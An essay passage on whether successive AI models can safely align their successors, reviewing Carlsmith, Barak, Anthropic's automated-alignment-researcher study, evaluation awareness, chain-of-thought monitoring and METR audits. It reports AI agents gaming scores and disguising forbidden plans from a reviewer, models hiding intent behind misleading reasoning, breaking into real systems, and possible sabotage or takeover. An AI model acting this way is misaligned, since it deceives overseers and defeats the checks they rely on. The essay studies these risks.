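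He names three main objections to his own strategy. People may be unable to judge the AIs' safety work, the AIs may sabotage that work in particular, and any AI capable enough to help may already be able to take over, so people would need a good deal of alignment before they could use it. The third is the circularity objection again. A reader of the essay also complained that his account fits a single developer, while humanity's survival depends on how all developers behave.

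In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets a lower target for the base case. He borrows the researcher Jan Leike's idea of an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It needn't be superintelligent, and it is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided should think they could build an alignment MVP.

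Some alignment research is easier for people to check than the rest. Much of it is empirical. For example, a researcher predicts that some change in training will reduce deception, then runs an experiment to test the prediction. People have a good record of judging work like this in other sciences. Other research is conceptual, such as deciding whether an argument for a model's safety is sound, and people can judge it only by thinking and arguing. Philosophers' lasting disagreements suggest that this doesn't work very well. Carlsmith would automate empirical research first and use it to test better ways of judging conceptual research.

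He also says the approach would be circular if building the first alignment MVP required a great deal of conceptual help from AIs, because that help could not come from an alignment MVP. He is cautiously optimistic that so much help won't be needed. On his reading, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute don't share that optimism. They think people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment, which would probably require a long pause in AI development.

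### Barak's doubt about an AI scientist

Barak wants AI to help with safety research, but he doubts the plan of building an AI that is expert at AI research, having it solve alignment, and only then deploying powerful AI. One of his two reasons in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* is the same worry behind his call for a fixed share of compute for safety, that there will be no gap between safety work and wide use of AI. People may recognise the arrival of human-level AI only afterwards, as they do with recessions. He expects that by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, AI will already be doing many jobs in which it could cause serious harm.

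His other reason is that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem. Safety needs many layers of protection, some of which people have to build in advance. An AI that finds software flaws is of little use to a company that can't send secure updates to its customers. An AI scientist would also browse the web and install other people's software, so attackers could reach it.

These objections are stronger against one great leap than against a chain of small steps, which doesn't need a decisive moment or a brilliant idea. The missing gap is still a problem, though, because each model is put to use, including on building its successor, before people have finished studying it. The intervals between models are also getting shorter. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen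 about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration. If a step that took eight months now takes four, and thorough checks take three, the checks go from less than half of the interval to three quarters of it.

Human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic, although METR sees signs that fully autonomous AI contributions will soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So people have helped develop each generation of AI so far, and they have little experience with generations developed without them.

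### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a fairly direct test of this step, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The misbehaviours included deception, flattery, power seeking and following instructions hidden in documents. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its scores on several tests before trying again. A separate AI monitor rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

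The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score. Anthropic reports figures from 26% to 96% across the ten faults. The best methods also improved the models on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

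The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, chance alone would put the top score more than two and a half standard errors above their true performance. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human one.

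In the part of the study closest to the chain, a weaker model had to correct a stronger one, instead of the usual reverse. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on a general capability index, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used some 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, a tool in which an AI stages conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

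That is encouraging evidence for one small step, since a slightly weaker model improved a slightly stronger one with few resources. However, the early Opus 4.8 had already had some training on alignment-related data, and Sonnet 5 was optimising the same score that measured its success. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which the step assumes. A 65% score doesn't mean a 65% chance of loyalty, because staged conversations could miss lapses concentrated in a few situations.

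The researchers worry most about faults that have no test, because an agent can't improve a score that nobody has defined. The dangerous faults may be rare, or new in the strongest models. Other faults may show up only after an AI has worked for days, which would make safety slower to improve than capability. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheats retested the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from its reviewer. None of these became a method that the researchers reported, though the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

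The agents also tended to converge, and 98% of their methods for flattery used one published technique. If many companies automate alignment research with the same few models, they may end up with the same remedies and gaps, which makes it harder to believe that their chains are independent. According to a further result summarised on Anthropic's research blog, teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Any large automated research effort would presumably use teams.

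### Recognising a loyal successor

At the end of each step, somebody has to decide whether the new model is loyal, and the arithmetic only assumed a 90% catch rate. Developers can estimate the rate by deliberately training disloyal models and seeing whether their checks find them, but the estimate covers only the kinds of disloyalty that people know how to produce.

The catch rate also depends on how many misaligned models notice that they are being tested. Suppose checks catch 90% of the misaligned models that don't notice and 10% of those that do. If half notice, the overall rate falls from 90% to 50%, and the chance of getting through ten steps falls from 78% to 31%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to the summer, lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation "may be more prevalent than we believe". When Sonnet 5 worked on Opus 4.8, the researchers rejected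 any method that made the model more aware of tests. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on being able to measure that awareness.

Developers also read the reasoning that models write down before they act. Chen and colleagues caught most of the cheating this way, as far as they can tell, but they don't assume that it will work on later models. One reason for doubt is that if a developer rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write what scores well, which makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the disclosures in Anthropic's report that the company had exposed its models' reasoning to this pressure "quite a lot".

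Reasoning can mislead even without such pressure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reconsiders cases in which its models broke into real systems during faulty tests. In the worst case, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite good evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic at first treated such statements as the models' actual beliefs, and later said that it should not have. A monitoring system that relied on the reasoning would have missed the case, because the reasoning misled it too. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

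In a simulated copy of that case, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is somewhat encouraging for the chain, but Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

The remaining kind of evidence is experience with earlier models, which the *Risk Report* uses much as the chain reply does. Part of Anthropic's case that its new models have no severe hidden misalignment is that its earlier models had none. Anthropic acknowledges the main weakness of this inference, which is that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

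### What outside audits have confirmed

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed that the present danger is low. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". They published a review by METR alongside the report. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR had an unredacted copy and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in some places.

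Reviewers' access has varied considerably. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the review as questioning the company's method while affirming that the risk is low.

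In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data by then, but readers can't retrace all of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

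Showing that a model poses low risk doesn't show that it is loyal. Anthropic's case for low risk rests partly on the claim that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, which will stop being true as models improve. Relying on each generation of models to align the next requires evidence about their motives that still holds when they could succeed at a takeover.

Audits also take time. In September Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. By then the company had built newer models than the ones under investigation.
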